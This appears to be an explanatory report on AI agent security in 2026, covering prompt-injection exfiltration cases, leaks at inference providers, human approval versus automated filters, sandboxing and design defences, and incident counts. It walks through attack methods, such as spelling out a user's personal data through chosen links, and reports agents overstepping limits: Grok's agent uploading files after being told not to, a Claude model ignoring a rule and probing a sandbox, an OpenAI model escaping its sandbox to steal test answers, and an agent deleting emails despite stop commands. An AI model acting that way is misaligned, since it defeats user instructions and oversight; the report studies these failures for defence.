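OpenClaw's appeal is easy to understand. It could combine many apps to do what its user had in mind, while an ordinary app offers only the functions its maker has built. Marcus quotes a technology journalist who installed it on a home computer and talked to it through the messaging service Telegram, sometimes by voice. It managed the journalist's notes, to-do list and Gmail, controlled the speakers and lights, and could give itself new features. The journalist wrote that to say it had changed their idea of a personal assistant "would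 be an understatement".

The journalist ran OpenClaw on a spare computer and used Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted attacks in Gray Swan's competition. Both were sensible precautions, though the second may not have been intended as one. But the spare computer protected only the files on the main one, so the agent could still reach the journalist's Gmail, and even Opus 4.5 had not withstood every attack.

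Many users also connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are supposed only to watch. By the end of January it had more than 770,000 active agents, which exchanged tips on tasks such as automating Android phones. An agent that held its user's passwords and used Moltbook had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, constant exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out by posting.

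Problems appeared on Moltbook within days. Researchers Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam set up an observatory to follow the site in real time. In their first report, they found substantial evidence that techniques for one AI to manipulate another were "both effective and scalable". People could apparently post there too, despite the rules. The news site 404 Media then reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent's account. This was an ordinary web development mistake that an attacker could exploit without tricking a model.

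Marcus advised anyone who cares about the security of their computer or the privacy of their data not to use OpenClaw. He also warned against typing a password on a friend's computer that has OpenClaw installed. His essay describes weaknesses and attempted attacks but doesn't report a confirmed theft from a user.

Some attempts to extract personal data have failed. In *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, Mihić describes spending a weekend trying to make the agent leak his personal email. The model detected the attempt almost immediately. He called this "the problem, not the solution", possibly because a user protected only by the model's judgement needs it to be right every time.

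### Does a useful agent have to see everything?

The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told Marcus that agents like OpenClaw are "operating as 'you'". Phones and computers normally limit what each program can reach. A phone game cannot open the banking app's data, and a browser's *same-origin policy* stops one website from reading what another has displayed. These rules work because the system can tell the programs apart. An agent that uses the user's own accounts and screen has the user's access, so Hamiel said the rules "don't apply".

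Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging service Signal, had raised a similar objection in March 2025. She argued that an agent would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages to find a concert, buy the tickets and tell some friends. It would therefore break down the separation between applications that protects people's data. This matters particularly to Signal because its encryption protects a message between two phones, but an agent on either phone could read the message after it is decrypted.

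Companies that make agents address these concerns mainly by giving users control. ChatGPT users, for instance, choose which accounts to connect. Such controls are useful when someone wants help with only one task, because an agent that books restaurants does not need to read the user's medical records.

These safeguards do less to address Whittaker's example. The user would have to approve all four kinds of access for the agent to organise the evening. Private messages and text from a ticket website could then end up in the same conversation. The user could give each job to a separate agent, but would then have to pass information between them, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save. Whittaker's objection would be much weaker if software outside the model could reliably control which data went where, and researchers are working on designs that do this.

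### A name, one letter at a time

A company can restrict its assistant far more than OpenClaw's users restricted theirs and still overlook a way for personal data to leak. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed this by getting Claude's chat assistant to spell out personal facts through the links it followed on his website. Those facts were already in Claude's memory, so the user did not have to type them into the conversation where the attack took place.

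The website displayed a message saying that Claude's web tool was limited, so the assistant would have to go through the site letter by letter to find the user's profile. Willison notes that the site showed this message only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A person who opened the same page to check it would not have seen the trap.

Anthropic's restriction on web addresses was not enough, because a choice between permitted addresses also conveys information. Choosing one of 26 links can identify a letter of the alphabet. Thirty such choices could spell out a name, a city and an employer, and each would look like an ordinary page visit.

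Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay him a reward. It then stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* describes this as preventing the attack "for now". The fix also limits the tool's use for research, which normally involves following links from one page to another. The personal facts are still in memory, and another attack could extract them by a different route.

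Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that the company's researchers had found earlier. It began with a link in Google's search results. The link opened Claude with hidden instructions to collect the user's private conversations and send them out through Anthropic's own file service. The attack needed no connected accounts or added tools, so it could expose what people had confided to Claude even if they had never linked an inbox to it.

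### Leaks at the company that runs the model

Thieves can also steal personal data without influencing the agent, because most agents send it to another company's computers. The agent resends the whole conversation every turn, so the inbox messages in the Lisbon example go out six times, and the final request contains the messages, the saved preferences and the purchase details. A request may also pass through several companies. OpenRouter, for example, gives programmers one connection to many *inference providers*, companies that run models for others.

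The industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to this data by putting *canary tokens*, or bait, in two million prompts, according to Moore (2026) in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords or keys, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. If anybody used one, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked.

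Attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about two hundred Amazon keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those as well.

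Some of the stolen requests carried a *zero data retention* setting, under which a provider should not routinely keep a prompt after answering it. But an intruder can copy the prompt while the provider processes it. Moore said a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (Constantin).

Data can also leak without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) ("Data-handling incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter") describes a marketplace where each request goes to the cheapest seller, who can read and keep the prompts. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems also opened links from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero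 retention.

Part of this has independent support. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers after its own investigations. The company also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the connections it offered, some only as a precaution, and said that nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, acknowledged that its security software had saved links from some customers' requests and opened some of them, even where the customer had chosen zero retention. MiniMax said it found no sign that the rest of the prompts or the answers had reached outsiders, and it switched the software off for the affected requests.

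The test can detect a leak only if somebody uses the bait. A thief who copied the prompts just to read the personal messages would have left no trace, so three is the minimum number of compromised providers. The results don't show what share of all prompts leak, because Dragos chose which services to test and how often.

An agent's software can also send out more data than its user expects. Hackaday reports that Grok's coding agent uploaded a user's entire project to its maker, xAI, along with the record of all earlier versions, which can include passwords the programmer has since deleted. When the user told the agent never to upload a file, it replied "OK" and began the upload anyway.

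## How well do the safeguards work?

One user told Grok's coding agent never to upload a file, Jason Lemkin imposed a code freeze, and PocketOS had a written ban on destructive commands. These safeguards were only instructions, and no software enforced them.

Companies have four better kinds of protection. They can have a person approve risky actions; train models to resist attacks and filter their inputs and outputs; restrict what an agent can access; or design the agent so that text from strangers cannot determine its actions. Approval, training and filters work only if a person or a model recognises the danger. Restricted access and careful design work even when nobody recognises it, but they prevent agents from doing some tasks people want them to do.

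### Asking a person

Before an agent runs a command, its software can show the command to the user and wait for a yes or no. This could stop accidents as well as attacks, because a user who sees that a command is dangerous can reject it without knowing why the agent requested it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

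Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, an automatic checker that reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%, so having people review what it allowed would have added little protection.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects, because nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The 89% figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a checker that blocked every command would score 100%. The closest figure Anthropic gives to a false-alarm rate comes from one customer, Gusto, where auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

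People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two thirds of the threats. But the players knew they were being tested, and about a third of the commands were threats, whereas in real work a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. Even these alert players often caught threats by blocking too many safe commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

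Asking users fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The rejections suggest that users read the plans, but they don't measure how well users spot danger, because some users presumably wanted something different.

People also tend to accept an agent's advice on larger decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. But if the agent had favoured a bad option, many might have accepted that too.

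An approval also has to cover only the exact action the user approved. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of Alice, who approves a reply to an email. If the software records only that she has approved one use of the email tool, her private data can be sent out under that approval because of an instruction hidden in the email, and the software then blocks the reply she wanted. Recording the exact message she approved prevents the software from sending the private data instead.

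An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a careful reviewer. A reviewer who refuses 90% of dangerous requests has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of approving at least one out of 25. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer with this refusal rate who never got tired. When an attacker fully controlled the agent and approval was the main defence, a severe action got through in 93% of cases. Limiting the number of requests per task helps, because the software can refuse any requests beyond the limit.

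The main drawback of requiring approval is that it interrupts users, and many avoid it. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or turned off prompts for a kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so those users no longer approve each command unless they change the setting.

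### Training and filters

Auto mode has two filters. A set of probes checks the text that tools return and warns Claude if the text looks like a planted instruction. A classifier checks the actions that Claude requests and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

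The classifier can prevent accidents too. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked Claude's request because the role gave much more access than the task required. PocketOS's agent similarly used a powerful token to fix a minor problem.

The model's training backs up the filters by making the model more likely to continue with the user's task when a web page or email contains other instructions. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, shows how much training and filters each contribute. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in the same scenarios, both with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one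 attempt succeeded.

| Test | Opus 4.8, no filters | Opus 4.8, with filters | Opus 5, no filters | Opus 5, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser (10 attempts per scenario) | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 3.7%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Writing code (200 attempts per scenario) | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen (200 attempts per scenario) | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |

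In the browser test, the filters helped far more than the new model did. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate to about a ninth. Adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 left one successful attack in 1,290 attempts.

The other two tests used the probes without the classifier, and the results were weaker. In the coding test, 0.18% of attempts succeeded overall, but all of those successes came from 4 of the 40 scenarios, where the rate was about 1.8%. An attacker who happened to target one of those four would have had a good chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. In the screen test, the probes did not reduce the number of scenarios that attackers could break with either model.

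More capable models were not always safer. Without filters, attacks in the browser test succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. With auto mode, neither model failed in any scenario. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models without equivalent filters may therefore get much less protection than a user of Anthropic's own products.

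Scores from different system cards are not comparable because the attacks change. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 failed 7% of the time in the coding test above, probably because the attacks had improved. Opus 4.6 did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

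A newer benchmark tests different companies' models on the same 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, taken from a later Gray Swan competition. According to Opus 5's system card, an attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With up to 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. The Claude models ran without filters, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had them.

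Resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every such test it includes. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models Anthropic tested.

Filters use extra computing for each action, and they sometimes block legitimate work. They also need constant updating. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic does not expect the same rate in ordinary use, where dangerous actions are less malicious. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about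 2% of those the old one had caught.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on access can work even if nobody recognises an attack. Giving each person or agent only the access they need, known as least privilege, would have saved PocketOS's database. It protects equally against a confused agent, a hijacked one and a careless employee.

Two incidents during the testing of Opus 5 show how a rule differs from a technical barrier. In one, Anthropic had told the model not to use a command-line program to fetch web pages. The model reasoned that the rule did not apply and used the program without telling the user. In the other, an earlier version of the model tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions to search the web, but failed because the sandbox lacked the necessary weakness. Another Claude model had exploited a similar weakness in some of its training environments, so a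 sandbox protects people only if its builders have closed such gaps. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

A sandbox also has to allow some outside access. An agent that repairs a website may need to download a software library, test a payment service and publish the result, and each of these has to be permitted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. A programmer who gets tired of this can run the agent outside the sandbox.

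Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a simple way to decide which access to remove. According to this rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes text that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

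If a task requires all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage such as deletions, because its third property includes any change the agent makes.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on a company's public account could publish a scam without access to any private data. Memory also makes the rule harder to apply one session at a time, because a note saved from a malicious page brings untrusted text into later sessions.

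OpenAI applied a similar idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting announced in February 2026 for people at high risk of attack, such as executives of prominent organisations. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so a request to an attacker's website never leaves OpenAI's network, and it switches off some other features. The browsing limit would have blocked an attack like Ayush Paul's, which spelled out a name through live page visits, but a malicious instruction in a stored page could still distort ChatGPT's answer. Users also lose access to current information and some useful tools, which is presumably why OpenAI made the setting optional.

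A less drastic approach is to remove tools only when they become dangerous. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email from a stranger and summarises it for her. The email contains an instruction to send the account number to the stranger by opening a web address. If the software stops the agent from opening web addresses as soon as it reads the email, the agent may still request the page, but the software won't open it.

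Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that this method prevents an injection from adding new leaks if the software withdraws every tool an injection could use and never returns it. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance and that each injected instruction causes a single action. If the software withdraws the tools after the agent has read the email, the attacker may already have obtained something else from the agent's memory, even if the agent hasn't yet opened the private file.

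Alice's summary doesn't need the web, so she loses nothing. But if she had asked the agent to read the email and reply to it, the agent could not have sent the reply. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action would also count as secure under his definition. A test of such a safeguard therefore has to measure how much work the agent can still complete.

### Designs that fix the plan first

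In the usual agent loop, the model reads a web page and then chooses the next action, so the page can influence the choice. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that separates the model that chooses the actions from the model that reads untrusted text.

Suppose the user in the Lisbon example asks the assistant to email the arrival time to the conference organiser, whose address is in the invitation. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

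1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the user's emails. It writes a short program that finds the invitation, extracts the organiser's address, looks up the arrival time and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software runs this program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the address, the software gives the invitation to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested value, an email address.
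4. The software labels every value with its source and with the people who may receive it. It records that the address came from an outside email and that the arrival time came from the user's private booking.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a set of written rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

If the invitation contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, the planning model never reads it. The second model reads it but has no tool for forwarding anything, although it can still return the wrong address. Because the software records that this address came from an email, a rule can require the user's approval before private information is sent there.

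An agent with this protection completes fewer tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues report that, in the AgentDojo simulations, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84%. The gap could be larger in work such as programming, where an agent often cannot plan the fifth step until it has the result of the fourth. A request to "do whatever Ana's email asks" is harder still, because the plan has to come from the email.

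CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. The second model can return a false summary of a report, and the user may act on it. The written rules must cover the right cases, and if they require approval too often, users will start to click through the requests, as Anthropic's testers did. Dongol's formal results do not apply to agents whose model chooses every call, and most agents in use today work this way.

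Aljumaily and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same principle on two small open models. A *monitor*, a program outside the model, allowed only the actions the user's task called for. Under attack, the smaller model requested the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%, but the monitor allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Adding a warning to the prompt was much less dependable. It reduced how often the smaller model followed the attacker's instructions from 67% to 65%, and the larger one from 86% to 55%.

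Better monitors blocked far more attacks. Of 33 working variations on the attacks, a carelessly written monitor allowed 18, a better one allowed 6 and the strictest allowed 1. In simulations, most of what got past the strictest monitor was misuse of permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to write a report could write a false one, and checking who receives the report would not catch that.

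These experiments used fixed attacks and models much weaker than current ones. The monitor's advantage should carry over better than the exact percentages, because its rules do not depend on how easily an attacker can manipulate the model.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

After Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, The Decoder ran the optimistic headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The browser test result of zero applies only with auto mode on, as the table shows. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

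Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and again none of the 720 attempts on any of the models succeeded.

A run of failures cannot prove that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. The usual upper bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

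(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 720 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, because an attack that fails once against a model will probably fail again. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%, so an attack could still work in as many as one situation out of 25.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and the attacks did not adapt to auto mode. They still succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's coding agent. (OpenAI has since updated that mode.) But even with auto mode off, the Claude models failed only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had very little to block, so the zero result with it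 on is weak evidence of how much protection it adds.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports a very different result for a targeted attack. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the plug-in leak in 2023, got past auto mode in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

Earlier defences also did well against fixed attacks but often failed against attacks adapted to them. One method marks untrusted text to show the model where it came from. Aljumaily and colleagues note that it reportedly cut the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT models from over 50% to under 2%. Researchers later adapted their attacks to twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the twelve, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

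Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test at Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks from Gray Swan's competition, so the researchers tested whether a stronger attacker could succeed. Their automated attacker could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. An attack succeeded if it made the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as a health tracker when the user wanted to book a tutoring session.

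Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the attacker in 66 of the 100 scenarios, or 87 when the researchers counted only the first 150 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 10. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, each withstood it in one.

The researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and most of the actions they asked for were harmless, so these results do not show that a thief could rob a third of Gemini's users. A model that would refuse to send out a password may still record a blood pressure reading. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, rather than whether it recognises a crime. They also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action.

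In a smaller comparison with the outside defences left on, the paper's attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a weaker model, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. An existing public attack tool succeeded in only 2.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks from weaker Gemini models in every scenario for the first 150 attempts, but its resistance fell to 87% when Argon attacked itself. A model with a perfect score this year could therefore score worse next year without changing, because attackers will have better models by then. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on a model's training alone.

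Prompt injection is therefore nearly solved only for known attacks on the best-protected products. Users of these products are much safer from a malicious email copied from an old attack than they were a year ago. They have less protection against a skilled attacker who studies the product. Anyone running an agent on one of the three open models without other safeguards has very little protection.

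### Better than a person or good enough?

Anthropic justifies auto mode by comparing it with what users were doing before. It also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were as serious as deleting live data, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it supports the same conclusion.

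Willison judges these systems by what an attacker can still do, so he argued that 99% is a failing grade. He also pointed out that auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, missed the other 11% (Willison).

Anthropic's comparison is more useful for assessing accidents. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. If the same rates held in practice, an agent in auto mode would have to request nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much damage as one with a human reviewer. Anthropic says auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. That is far short of an eightfold increase, although people may also give riskier work to agents with more freedom.

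Willison's standard is better for judging protection against attacks, because an attacker can look for the commands that auto mode misses and use only those. Comparing auto mode with inattentive users gives little information about how hard those commands are to find. Valuable data is safest when users keep the filters on and also limit the agent's access, so that an attack that gets past the filters can steal or destroy little.

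Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A person who reviews one important change a week has a better chance of noticing a problem than the testers in the experiment, who caught little while answering a long series of routine requests.

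## How much harm has been done, and could it become catastrophic?

When readers discussed Willison's "lethal trifecta" on an internet forum, one objected that it "isn't lethal at all" and found it disturbing that anybody would use the word without considering what much more powerful AI might do. Another replied that people often use "lethal" loosely.

AI agents could cause people to lose money, data or time. They could also cause deaths, or even threaten civilisation by killing so many people or doing so much damage that societies could not recover. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence that agents had caused losses of the first kind, but very little that they had killed anyone. The case that they could threaten civilisation rests on argument alone.

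### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by RockCyber. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new database entries for May to July, up from the 108 Atherton counted for November to January.

Few of these entries are about agents. Atherton put only 11 of the 148 in the group that covers agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while 27 were scams or impersonations. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, labels 51% of incidents as intentional. The systems involved were most often built to make deepfake videos.

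Even the 11 entries cover different kinds of incidents, including a ransomware attack and a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition. Only one is about an agent destroying its own user's data. An OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. That happened in February, months before the entry appeared.

The totals also depend on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 entries are about manipulated media in Kosovo, more than are about agents. Atherton noticed reports about Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

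The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a far larger count. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet. The monitor finds events through a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor's entries for 5 December include a South Korean pupil who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, and a speech in which the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service warned about AI. The total therefore reflects worried news coverage more than damage.

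The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for AI misbehaviour in conversations that people had shared on X. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the centre found 698 incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or ignoring their instructions, in more than 180,000 transcripts. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. People share strange conversations far more often than dull ones, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than the sample's rate of about one incident per 260 transcripts. Part of the rise may come from more people using agents and posting about them.

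Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a reason to collect such cases. Even if all 188 are genuine, calculating a failure rate would also require the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Only the companies that run agents know how many sessions they host. Many failures also stay private, because a firm that loses a database and restores it within hours has little reason to tell a journalist. Press coverage can also exaggerate the harm done by AI, as it did when newspapers blamed an AI agent for the lost Swedish television season.

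### The largest losses

Financial losses are easier to compare than incidents. The largest theft in which AI had a documented role took place on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's account of the theft.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that did not exist, he downloaded its coding test, which contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.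 Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, adds that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement. In the headline, Landymore attributes the theft to "vibe coding". This overstates the connection, because a fake advertisement can offer any kind of software and the theft depended on the later job interview.

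The internal AI tool is more relevant because it apparently gave the intruders a way into other systems, which supports Marcus's point that access matters. But the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, and hackers in that position have often spread through a company without using AI. The theft is weak evidence about what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* (Altus, 2026) reports that the exchange promised to absorb all customer losses and had already replaced 98% of the assets from its reserves. Customers may therefore lose nothing, but Binance is still missing about $3.5 billion.

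OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a second large theft. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard devices, which store cryptocurrency. The tools missed a flaw in how the software's components interacted, and thieves used it to steal over $100 million. In May, according to one of Atherton's entries, somebody on X used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

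| Loss | What the AI system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| $6.3 billion (Binance) | Helped intruders reach two developers' systems | Planned the theft, deceived an engineer, stole credentials and ran the script |
| Over $100 million (Coldcard) | Missed a flaw during a review | Wrote or approved the flawed software, then exploited it |
| $200,000 (Grok-linked bot) | Sent the tokens | Wrote the deceptive message |
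| $31.43 (Geoffrey Fowler's eggs) | Bought the eggs without approval | Asked only for a search |

In these four cases, the more the AI system was to blame, the smaller the loss. Four cases don't establish a rule, but a simple explanation is that people have so far given most agents access only to small sums, while the largest sums sit behind several layers of protection that only skilled thieves can get through. This could change as people put agents in charge of larger accounts.

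### Has the "Challenger disaster" happened?

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its rockets had failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely, and managers had come to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

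Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the 2023 plug-in leak, saw the same process in AI. He wrote that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab*. On the same reasoning, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within the year, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*.

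On 8 August, Willison repeated the prediction, although he hoped to be wrong. Anthropic had just published strong results for auto mode, and he replied with an attack that he did not think any version of it could stop. In this attack, a software package comes with instructions to download some files with a particular program before running the tests. Such instructions are normal, but when the agent follows them, the program steals the user's data.

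Three events in 2026 come close to what he predicted. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills with their safety restrictions reduced. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) explains that a model escaped from OpenAI's sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

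The break-in was a serious security failure, but not the kind Willison had in mind, because no outsider had hijacked the models and the known damage was small. It also isn't an example of harm from mediocre AI, since a less capable model would have failed the test and stayed in the sandbox.

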